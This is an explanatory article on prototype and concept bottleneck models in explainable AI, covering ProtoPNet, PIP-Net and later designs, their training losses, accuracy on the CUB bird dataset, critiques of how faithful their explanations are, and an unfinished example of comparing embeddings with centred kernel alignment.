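# Concept-based and prototype models in explainable AI: how learned concepts differ from an opaque model's internal representations

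## What are prototype models and concept-based models, and how do they differ from opaque networks?

Prototype models and concept-based models are neural networks that compute each prediction through an intermediate stage designed for people to read. In a prototype model, that stage holds similarity scores between the input and a set of stored examples. In a concept-based model, it holds scores for named properties such as "red beak". Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems' decisions understandable. Most of the work concerns images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on prototype models, 42 of which deal with images. The models are usually tested on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species.

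### From a photograph to an embedding

A computer stores a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the best-known prototype network, used images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. No single number carries much information about the species. The part of a neural network called the backbone passes these numbers through many layers, each combining the numbers from the layer before, to produce a far more useful list called the embedding. In Chen and colleagues' networks, the embedding was a 7-by-7 grid of positions, each corresponding to a region of the photograph and holding 128, 256 or 512 numbers. An embedding is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Training tends to put photographs of the same species near one another in this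 space, which is called the embedding space or latent space.

In its last step, an ordinary classifier multiplies the numbers in the embedding by learned weights for each of the 200 species, adds up the products, and predicts the species with the highest total. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but the numbers in the embedding have no stated meaning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows a single unit from an ordinary network that responds strongly both to dining tables and to Greek-style buildings, and notes that information about any one concept can be spread across the whole embedding space. People call such a network opaque, or a black box, because someone who inspected every weight would still not know why it classified the photograph as a clay-colored sparrow rather than a Brewer's sparrow.

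### Explaining a network afterwards, or building one to be read

One response is to leave the network unchanged and fit a post-hoc explanation to it after training. For images, this is often a relevance map (many papers say saliency map), which shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. On the sparrow, it might highlight the head and the wing bars. In *xAI-CV*, a survey of methods for computer vision, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) count it as an advantage that such maps work on a trained network without retraining. They also report that several methods produce similar maps even after researchers randomise the network's weights, which should not happen if the maps reflect what the network has learned.

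The alternative is a transparent model, whose designers route the prediction through a stage that people are supposed to be able to interpret. "Transparent" describes the designers' aim, and whether people can interpret the stage is an open question. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

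An explanation in this field is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would equal the original and make it unnecessary. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which one. An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model made them. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions closely and still mislead a defendant about how the model reached them. Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two relevance maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and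 one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them.

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, the explanation should be the model's own calculation. For images, she points to prototype networks and writes that their explanations "are the actual computations of the model".

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules, about age, sex and prior offences, that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. She conjectures that a finite dataset usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and that a large enough set probably includes a readable one. The evidence for this is better for data in which each input already means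 something, such as a person's age, than for images, where individual pixels have no meaning on their own.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of post-hoc methods in science. Oh accepts much of the critics' case, including a proof that widely used methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer a network's behaviour, but argues that scientists routinely learn from simplifications they know to be imperfect. If a post-hoc explanation of a medical model suggests a hypothesis about a disease, and experiments then support it, the explanation was useful whether or not it matched the network exactly. That seems right for discovery, but the argument is much weaker for Rudin's defendant, who gets one decision and no follow-up experiment.

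There are also practical reasons to use post-hoc methods. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, mentions legal proceedings, where somebody may have to explain a model long after its designers finished it. It adds that post-hoc methods often work on transparent models too, so choosing one approach does not rule out the other. The survey also repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability "is merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted".

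### Prototype models

Prototype models descend from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by looking up the solutions to similar old ones. The simplest version is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which dates from 1951. It stores every training photograph, finds the k stored photographs closest to a new one, and takes a majority vote of their labels. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a prototype model with no limit on the number of prototypes. The neighbours are the explanation, though Rudin and colleagues note that searching all the stored photographs is slow and that the nearest ones may be poor representatives of their class. Learning vector quantization, an early method associated with Teuvo Kohonen, keeps only one or a few prototypes per class. For each training example, it finds the nearest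 prototype, pulls it closer if the classes agree, and pushes it away if they do not. A new input gets the class of its nearest prototype.

Everything here depends on the measure of distance, and raw pixels are a bad one, since two photographs of the same sparrow on different branches can differ almost everywhere. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, moved the comparison into embedding space, and let the network learn that space together with the prototypes. Their network turns an image $x$ into an embedding $z = f(x)$, measures its squared distance to each of $m$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and gives class $k$ the score

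$$s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\,\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2,$$

where the $W_{kj}$ are weights. With one prototype per class, a weight of −1 for a class's own prototype and 0 for the rest, the highest score simply goes to the class of the nearest prototype, as in learning vector quantization. Usually the network learns the weights. Two extra penalties act during training. One is small when every prototype lies close to the embedding of some training image, the other when every training image lies close to some prototype.

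A prototype of this kind is still only a list of numbers, 40 of them in Li and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. To view it as an image, they needed a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into a picture. They trained the decoder together with the rest of the model, with a penalty for poor reconstructions. With 15 prototypes, the model classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for a similar plain network.

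Digits are an easy case. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures on natural photographs. Whole-image prototypes are also clumsy, because a bird's head may resemble one stored photograph and its wings another. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which takes its topping from something like a strawberry pancake recipe and the rest from a plain cheesecake. ProtoPNet, the network that Chen and colleagues built, compares parts of images. It ties each prototype to a patch of a real training photograph, so it doesn't need a decoder.

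### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model fixes the meanings of its intermediate numbers in advance. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used named attributes in this way to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues did the same for animals, but networks trained straight from pixels to labels later overtook these models in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks. Its bird model first gives a photograph 112 scores, for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those scores alone, using a single weighted sum per species. A birder can also intervene by correcting a wrong score, such as the one for wing colour, and seeing whether the predicted species changes.

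The results bear on Rudin's claim about accuracy because the bottleneck models were less accurate than an ordinary network on one task but not on the other. On CUB-200-2011, they misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3% of the test birds, depending on how the researchers trained them, while an ordinary network misidentified 17.5%. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

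### What lies beneath the readable stage

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write both prototype models and concept-based models as $h(g(f(x)))$, where $f$ is the backbone, $g$ computes the prototype or concept scores, and $h$ turns those scores into a prediction.

| Model | Backbone $f$ | Stage $g$ | Final step $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | pretrained image network | none | weighted sum of embedding values |
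| Prototype model | pretrained image network | similarity to stored examples | usually a weighted sum of similarities |
| Concept bottleneck model | pretrained image network | scores for named concepts | often a weighted sum of concept scores |

The backbone column is the same in every row. Chen and colleagues took layers from standard networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and added two small layers and a prototype layer on top. Koh and colleagues started with another standard network, Inception-v3. Both teams then trained the backbone further, but nothing in either design makes its inner layers easier to read, so the sparrow photograph still goes through millions of weights before the model produces anything readable.

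Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may be unable to follow the whole mapping from image to features, but argue that the person may still be able to check by eye that the network has picked out a particular feature. For example, if the display pairs the sparrow's head with a stored image of a sparrow's head, the viewer can see that the pairing makes sense. The reliability of this check depends on people as much as on the network, so it can't be judged from the architecture alone.

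### Three separate claims

Elhadri and colleagues list the reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last step is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are claims of *readable computation*. A person can take the sparrow's similarity scores, do the multiplication, and get the network's answer. The third is a claim of *human meaning*, which requires that the network respond to what a person sees in the prototype. Chen and colleagues also write that their training penalties shape the latent space into "a semantically meaningful clustering structure", which implies a *different embedding* from the one an opaque network would learn.

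A model can have a readable computation without a different embedding. Some researchers freeze the backbone of a finished opaque network and train only the concept scores and the final step. They call the result a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. "Post-hoc" refers to when they add the bottleneck. The predictions do run through it, and the final computation is as readable as in any other bottleneck model. The embedding is the same as the opaque network's because the backbone is the same. When the backbone and the prototypes are trained together, the embedding can change, but then it is hard to tell which of the two was responsible for the result. For this reason, *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which builds a readable classifier on a frozen medical network, includes no numerical comparison with jointly trained prototype networks.

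A readable computation can also lack human meaning. Suppose the sparrow's attribute scores were replaced with sums that use random weights, but the labels stayed the same. The score marked "wing colour" would have nothing to do with wing colour, even though the prediction would still depend only on the listed scores and a person could still check the arithmetic. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with random scores can reach competitive accuracy.

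They also explain how. Suppose the embeddings $a$ vary in only $m$ independent directions, so that $a = Uz$ for some shorter list $z$ of $m$ numbers. Let $P$ be a random matrix that produces $K$ scores, $c = Pa$, with $K$ at least as large as $m$. In the simplest case of their proof, the final step can then recover the embedding exactly,

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised way of undoing a matrix. From there it can apply the opaque network's own weights. The whole of this is still one weighted sum per species, so it passes as a readable final step while doing nothing but rebuilding the opaque classifier. High accuracy therefore tells a user nothing about whether the scores deserve their names. Limiting each prediction to a handful of concepts makes the trick harder, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models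 from Mechanistic Explanations*, compare models under such a limit partly for that reason.

Trained concept scores can also lack meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc methods to concept bottleneck models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Prototypes have the same weakness. Baniecki and Biecek produced bird classifiers that were right about 85% of the time although all their prototypes came from photographs of cars. Even when the prototype is a real sparrow's head, a viewer may not know which features the match is based on. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ask, "Is it comparing the color or the shape?" *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes two patches that the network matched because of their texture,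 although people would probably call them dissimilar.

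## How does a prototype network classify an image?

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing every region with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in the CUB-200-2011 dataset, and adding up the similarities. Most later prototype networks are variations on this scheme.

### From patches to points

The backbone's 7-by-7 grid gives 49 patch embeddings, and every prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length as one of them. For each patch embedding $z$, the network computes the squared distance $d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$ and converts it into a similarity:

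$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Most of the scale separates close matches from very close ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, for example, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, and the network keeps only the highest as the prototype's score. On the photograph of the clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The score measures how strongly a part is present anywhere in the photograph, so a head in the top left corner counts as much as one in the middle.

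The positions still matter for the display. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. They do the same for the training image that supplied the prototype, and the two rectangles make up the "this looks like that" pair. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, point out that this assumes a position in the grid still corresponds to the same position in the photograph after the image passes through the backbone.

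In the last step, the network takes a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities for each species. Chen and colleagues print part of the sum for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, next to the sum for the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied (head prototype) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied (wing prototype) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
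| Red-bellied (third prototype) | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded (first prototype) | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded (second prototype) | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded (third prototype) | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

The red-bellied woodpecker's total is 15.85 points higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker's. The network converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each total and then scales the results to add up to 1. A lead of 15.85 points makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable as the red-cockaded one. The three prototypes shown in the figure contribute 16.929 of the red-bellied woodpecker's points, a little over half, and the rest come from prototypes that the figure doesn't show.

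The computation is readable in that anyone can redo it, but the full version is long. When Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet, an average of 1,348 prototypes per bird photograph had more than a tenth of the highest similarity score. However, about 99.3% of the weights were practically zero, which leaves around 14 per species, so a person could check the total for one species in a few minutes. Checking why the other 199 species scored lower would take much longer.

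### How training moves the embedding

Training has three stages, which Chen and colleagues can repeat several times. In the first, they train the backbone and the prototypes together and hold the final weights fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. They minimise

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

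where CrsEnt is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the other two terms. Those are the cluster cost and the separation cost:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z \in \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z \in \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

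Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training photographs, $y_i$ is its species, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of ten prototypes for that species.

For each photograph, the cluster cost selects the closest pairing of one of the 49 patches with one of the ten prototypes of the right species. The gradient of $\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$ with respect to $z$ is $2(z - p_j)$, so a training step pulls the patch straight towards the prototype and, by the same reasoning, the prototype towards the patch. Training can only move the patch by changing the backbone's weights, which also shifts the embeddings of other photographs.

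The separation cost applies the same calculation to the 1,990 prototypes of the wrong species, but with a minus sign. If a patch of a clay-colored sparrow lies close to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow, training therefore pushes the two apart. The fixed weight of −0.5 reinforces this, because a strong match with a Brewer's sparrow prototype lowers the clay-colored sparrow's score.

Patches of the same species should therefore gather around that species' prototypes. These clusters may not correspond to heads and wings, because the formulas contain species labels but no information about body parts. If red-cockaded woodpeckers always sat on the same kind of bark, a patch of bark would keep both costs as low as a wing would. A photograph also needs only one good match to keep its cluster cost low, so these two terms don't prevent a species' ten prototypes from being redundant.

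### Projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a free point in embedding space and usually coincides with no photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of its species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains all the patches from that species' training photographs, which is roughly 1,500 candidates at about 30 photographs per species. From then on, the prototype is the embedding of a patch that a person can look at.

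Moving 2,000 prototypes changes every similarity, and could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it doesn't. Roughly, a correct prediction survives if each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the nearest patch of the photograph, and if the right species was already well ahead. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets what counts as a short way. For the right species, a prototype may move by at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ times its distance from the patch, which is about 14% for $\delta = 0.3$. With $m'$ prototypes per species, the right species then loses at most

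$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

points, and no wrong species gains more than that. A lead of $2\Delta_{\max}$ is therefore enough. The theorem also assumes that each prototype's nearest patch in the photograph stays the nearest, and that the final weights are exactly 1 and 0.

This guarantee covers only predictions with a large lead. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ lies between 2 and 2.25 for every allowed $\delta$, so with ten prototypes per species the required lead never falls below 13.9 points, even if projection barely moves the prototypes. The woodpecker's lead of 15.85 points would be enough for $\delta$ below about 0.3, ignoring the small differences in the weights. The theorem would not cover a close call between two sparrows. The limit on movement is also strictest for the best matches, where the distance is already tiny. Projection may still leave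 close calls unchanged in practice, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) note in *This Looks Better than That* that projection may lower accuracy early in training and that the effect subsides later.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes, which leaves the embedding unchanged, and adjust only the final weights. To avoid reasoning by absence, such as "this is a red-bellied woodpecker because no part of it looks like a red-cockaded one", they penalise the size of the weights between a species and other species' prototypes, which drives them from −0.5 towards zero. With everything else frozen, the optimisation problem is convex, so any minimum the procedure finds is the best one.

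Schlinge and colleagues couldn't reproduce the near-zero weights when they initialized them at −0.5, so they initialized them at zero instead. Even then, the retrained bird model ended up with about one negative weight for every four positive ones, so some reasoning by absence remained.

### Accuracy and evidence in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same backbones and training images. They cropped the photographs to the bird using the dataset's bounding boxes.

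| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet did better with the two VGG backbones and worse with the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the class scores from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it also tripled the number of prototypes to read. Accuracy was lower on uncropped photographs, where three single networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7% and their combination scored 80.8%.

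The evidence that the prototypes mean something to people was much weaker. Chen and colleagues inspected the patches in the training and test images that were nearest to a prototype. For one prototype they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, for another yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and for a third the feet of a gull. They report that the nearest patches of a prototype generally share a concept. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species usually showed background, and the paper describes a way to remove these prototypes automatically.

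Other researchers had measured how well parts of a network match labelled concepts, but "This Looks Like That" decided against this: "we do not focus on quantifying unit interpretability of our network". The paper explains that Broden, the existing dataset for such measurements, covers scenes and everyday objects and might lack the features that distinguish birds. This is a fair objection to Broden, but the paper's own bird dataset, CUB-200-2011, records where the beak, wings and other parts are in each photograph, and later researchers used those records for such measurements.

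Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues made one such measurement in *PIP-Net*. For each prototype, they took the ten test photographs with the highest similarity and calculated purity, the share whose matching patches contained the centre of the same body part. ProtoPNet's average purity was 0.46, so on average fewer than half of a prototype's ten best patches matched the same part. Low purity isn't always a fault, because a prototype for "anything bright blue" would make sense to a person and still score badly. But such a low average is hard to reconcile with the idea that prototypes generally represent single parts.

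Removing the background prototypes doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Schlinge and colleagues did so, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they interpret as evidence that the network had been relying on the removed prototypes. This evidence is weak because the drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs. Pruning also barely changed the model's overlap with the background, which suggests that the procedure missed many of the background prototypes.

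### PIP-Net: prototypes without species labels

Nauta and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that images of the same class should share prototypes. In their example, a clip-art picture belongs to the first class if it contains a sun or a dog, and to the second if it contains neither. A single prototype that matches both suns and dogs could satisfy ProtoPNet's loss terms and classify every picture correctly, even though it would make no sense to anyone.

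PIP-Net, published in 2023, learns prototypes before it uses any labels. Each number in a patch embedding is the score for one prototype, so the network doesn't store prototypes as separate points. A softmax makes the scores at each position add up to 1, so a higher score for one prototype leaves less for the others. As in ProtoPNet, the network keeps the highest score for each prototype across the image.

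During this first phase, the researchers make two altered versions of each training image, with different colours for example, that a person would still regard as showing the same thing. Let $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ be the scores for the same patch in the two versions, on a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The alignment loss is

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\big(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\big).$$

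If both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, the dot product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both split it evenly between the same two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours agreement between the versions and a clear choice of one prototype.

The network could cheat by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype. A second term prevents this:

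$$L_T = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_{b,d}\Big) + \varepsilon\Big)$$

Here $p_{b,d}$ is the score of prototype $d$ in image $b$, $B$ is the number of images in a training batch, and $D$ is the number of prototypes. Because tanh levels off close to 1, the term penalises prototypes that never appear but hardly distinguishes between rare and common ones, so a prototype for sky can appear more often than one for beaks.

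Nauta and colleagues add the species labels only in the second phase, when they train everything together. The final weights can't be negative, which rules out reasoning by absence, and training pushes most of them to zero. On CUB-200-2011, PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone reached 84.3% accuracy with 495 prototypes. About ten of them appeared in an average prediction, four of which counted towards the predicted species.

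Non-negative weights also let the network abstain, because every class scores close to zero when none of the relevant prototypes is present. Nauta and colleagues tested this on a network for cat and dog breeds, with thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs. The network wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. However, the scores at each position must add up to 1 even for an unfamiliar patch, so abstaining works only if those scores fall on prototypes with zero weight or are spread thinly over many prototypes.

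The purity of PIP-Net's prototypes was 0.93 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.65 with a ResNet backbone, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet on a ResNet. The training method helped, but much of the improvement came with the change of backbone. PIP-Net also divides the image more finely, into 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions. Schlinge and colleagues retrained the models with the same ResNet-50 backbone and 7-by-7 grid. PIP-Net still classified birds most accurately, at 74.0%, ahead of ProtoPNet at 70.2% and ProtoPool, a model that shares about 200 prototypes among all the species, at 67.3%. All three figures are low, partly because the researchers trained on little more than half of the photographs and kept the rest for validation and testing.

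In exchange, PIP-Net loses ProtoPNet's direct link between a prototype and its displayed patch. In ProtoPNet, each prototype is the embedding of the patch displayed for it. In PIP-Net, researchers choose the displayed patches after training by finding the ones that score highest. Chen and colleagues had objected to finding prototypes in other networks this way, because pictures found afterwards take no part in the computation. PIP-Net uses the prototype scores to classify an image, but not the displayed patches.

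### ProtoPNeXt: the same design, better tuned

By 2024 ProtoPNet had many successors, most of them more accurate than the original. Willard and colleagues asked how much of the improvement came from the new designs. They built ProtoPNeXt, a common framework for such models, and gave each variant the same twelve days of computing time for an automatic search over training settings.

The change that mattered most was a small one. They replaced ProtoPNet's distance with cosine similarity,

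$$\cos(z, p_j) = \frac{z \cdot p_j}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert p_j \rVert},$$

which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. With each of six backbones, the first settings they tried with cosine similarity beat the best they ever found with distance. Prototypes with movable parts, a more elaborate design from 2022, brought little further improvement.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, the modified ProtoPNet reached 87.0% accuracy on uncropped photographs, then a record for prototype models. That model was selected for its accuracy on the test images. Selecting on separate validation images, which is fairer, gave 86.4%. Pretraining the backbone on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plant and animal species, contributed to both results. With a smaller ResNet-34 trained on general photographs, the best result was 75.3%, slightly below the ordinary network's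 76.0%.

Willard and colleagues then repeated the search, this time to maximize accuracy multiplied by a score for prototype quality. The score averages how few prototypes the model uses, how little noise affects them, and how consistently they match the same body part. With ResNet-50, the quality score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. The resulting model has 253 prototypes, slightly more than one per species. This fits Rudin's conjecture about the Rashomon set, although the score is only a proxy for how people would judge the prototypes.

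### Fixed prototypes and frozen backbones

Two designs from 2026 simplify training by fixing part of the model. ProtoPNet trains the prototypes and the embedding together, so each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training. It assigns each species five axes of a 1,000-dimensional space and trains the network to fit them. As in PIP-Net, prototypes compete for each patch through a softmax. Each prototype's highest score goes into the embedding, which the network scales to length 1. A species' score depends on the distance from the embedding to the point of length 1 midway between the species' five axes. Because the embedding and these points all have the same length, the model predicts the species whose five coordinates have the largest sum. OPAL trains in a single stage, with no cluster cost, separation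 cost or projection.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the backbone unchanged. It first learns prototypes without labels, typically about ten per class, by assigning each patch to its most similar prototype and moving the prototype towards the patches assigned to it. It then trains a layer of non-negative weights on top. The embedding is still that of the opaque network, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

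Both papers compare their model with an ordinary network on the same backbone:

| Model | Backbone | Prototype model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.9% | 88.4% |

The results in the table suggest that a prototype model on a modern backbone can come within a point or two of a well-trained ordinary network, which supports Rudin's view that a model can be readable without losing much accuracy. Carretero and colleagues go further and conclude that their prototype model, OPAL, outperforms its opaque counterpart. But the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 72.6% in their experiments and 84.5% in those of Janusz and colleagues, a larger difference than any between a prototype model and its counterpart in the table. OPAL beats the first of these networks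 but would lose to the second, which was better trained.

### Vision transformers

The most accurate recent models use a vision transformer as their backbone. It cuts the image into small squares and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, and in each block an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. This mixing helps accuracy but makes it harder to tie a prototype to one part of the image, because by the last block the token at the position of the beak also carries information from the tail and the background.

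Designers have responded by restricting each prototype to a neighbourhood of tokens, as in ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, or by tying prototypes to parts that the network discovers. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested whether these models base a part's score on that part. For every region that a model uses in its explanation, they removed all other tokens and ran the region through the transformer alone. A network may fail this test only because it has never seen isolated regions, so they also retrained the last blocks and the final layer on such regions.

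| Model | Whole image | Regions in isolation | In isolation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| Model by Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

ProtoViT's collapse is partly due to the regions it uses, since it recovered to 44.8% with larger ones. The general pattern is still clear, and a test on the pixels supports it. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a region with the average colour, the transformer version of ProtoPNet kept 83.7% of the evidence it had attributed to that region. A rectangle around the head therefore doesn't prove that the evidence came from the head.

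IsoPartFormer, a model by Tomczyk and colleagues, sends each of six parts of the bird through the transformer separately. It compares each part, and each of the 15 pairs of parts, with one prototype per species and adds up the similarities. Two parts can exchange information only in the term for their pair, which the explanation shows. In November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues reported 91.9% accuracy on CUB-200-2011, the highest among the prototype models they compared and 0.7 percentage points below the same model with unrestricted attention. Part of the lead comes from a very large backbone. With a standard-sized one, IsoPartFormer scored 90.7%, still ahead of the 89.2% scored by Zhu and colleagues' model.

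The network computes each part's score from that part's pixels alone, so the evidence for a part can only come from those pixels. This doesn't answer Ma and colleagues' question of whether colour or shape produced a match.

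## What would it mean for two networks to have different embeddings?

If "different" just means that the numbers differ, a transparent model trained separately from its opaque counterpart will have a different embedding. So will two opaque networks with the same design and the same training photographs, provided their weights start from different random values. A useful comparison has to specify what kind of difference matters, and there are at least five candidates:

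| What differs | Example with two bird classifiers | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | One has a single number for "red beak", the other spreads it over many numbers | Matching individual units |
| Distances | One puts birds with similar beaks close together, the other birds with similar wings | Centred kernel alignment (CKA) |
| Information | One records beak colour, the other discards it | Linear probes, stitching |
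| Concepts | Only one responds to spotted wings as a group | Concept matching |
| Use of the image | One relies on the head, the other on the branch | Relevance maps |

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues made CKA the standard measure of similarity in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), but they also called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it isn't clear which aspects of an embedding should count.

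### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares two networks on the same set of inputs. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in the first network's embedding, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network. The embeddings can have different lengths. After subtracting each column's average, which centres the embeddings, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

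where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator also has a more intuitive form:

$$\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (x_i \cdot x_j)(y_i \cdot y_j)$$

The dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ measures how similar inputs $i$ and $j$ are in the first embedding, and $y_i \cdot y_j$ does the same for the second. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one embedding are also similar in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

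Suppose four birds have every combination of two traits, and a network represents each bird with two numbers. The table shows this embedding and three altered versions:

| Bird | Original | Rotated by 45° | First axis stretched threefold | Second axis removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red beak, spotted wing | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Red beak, plain wing | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
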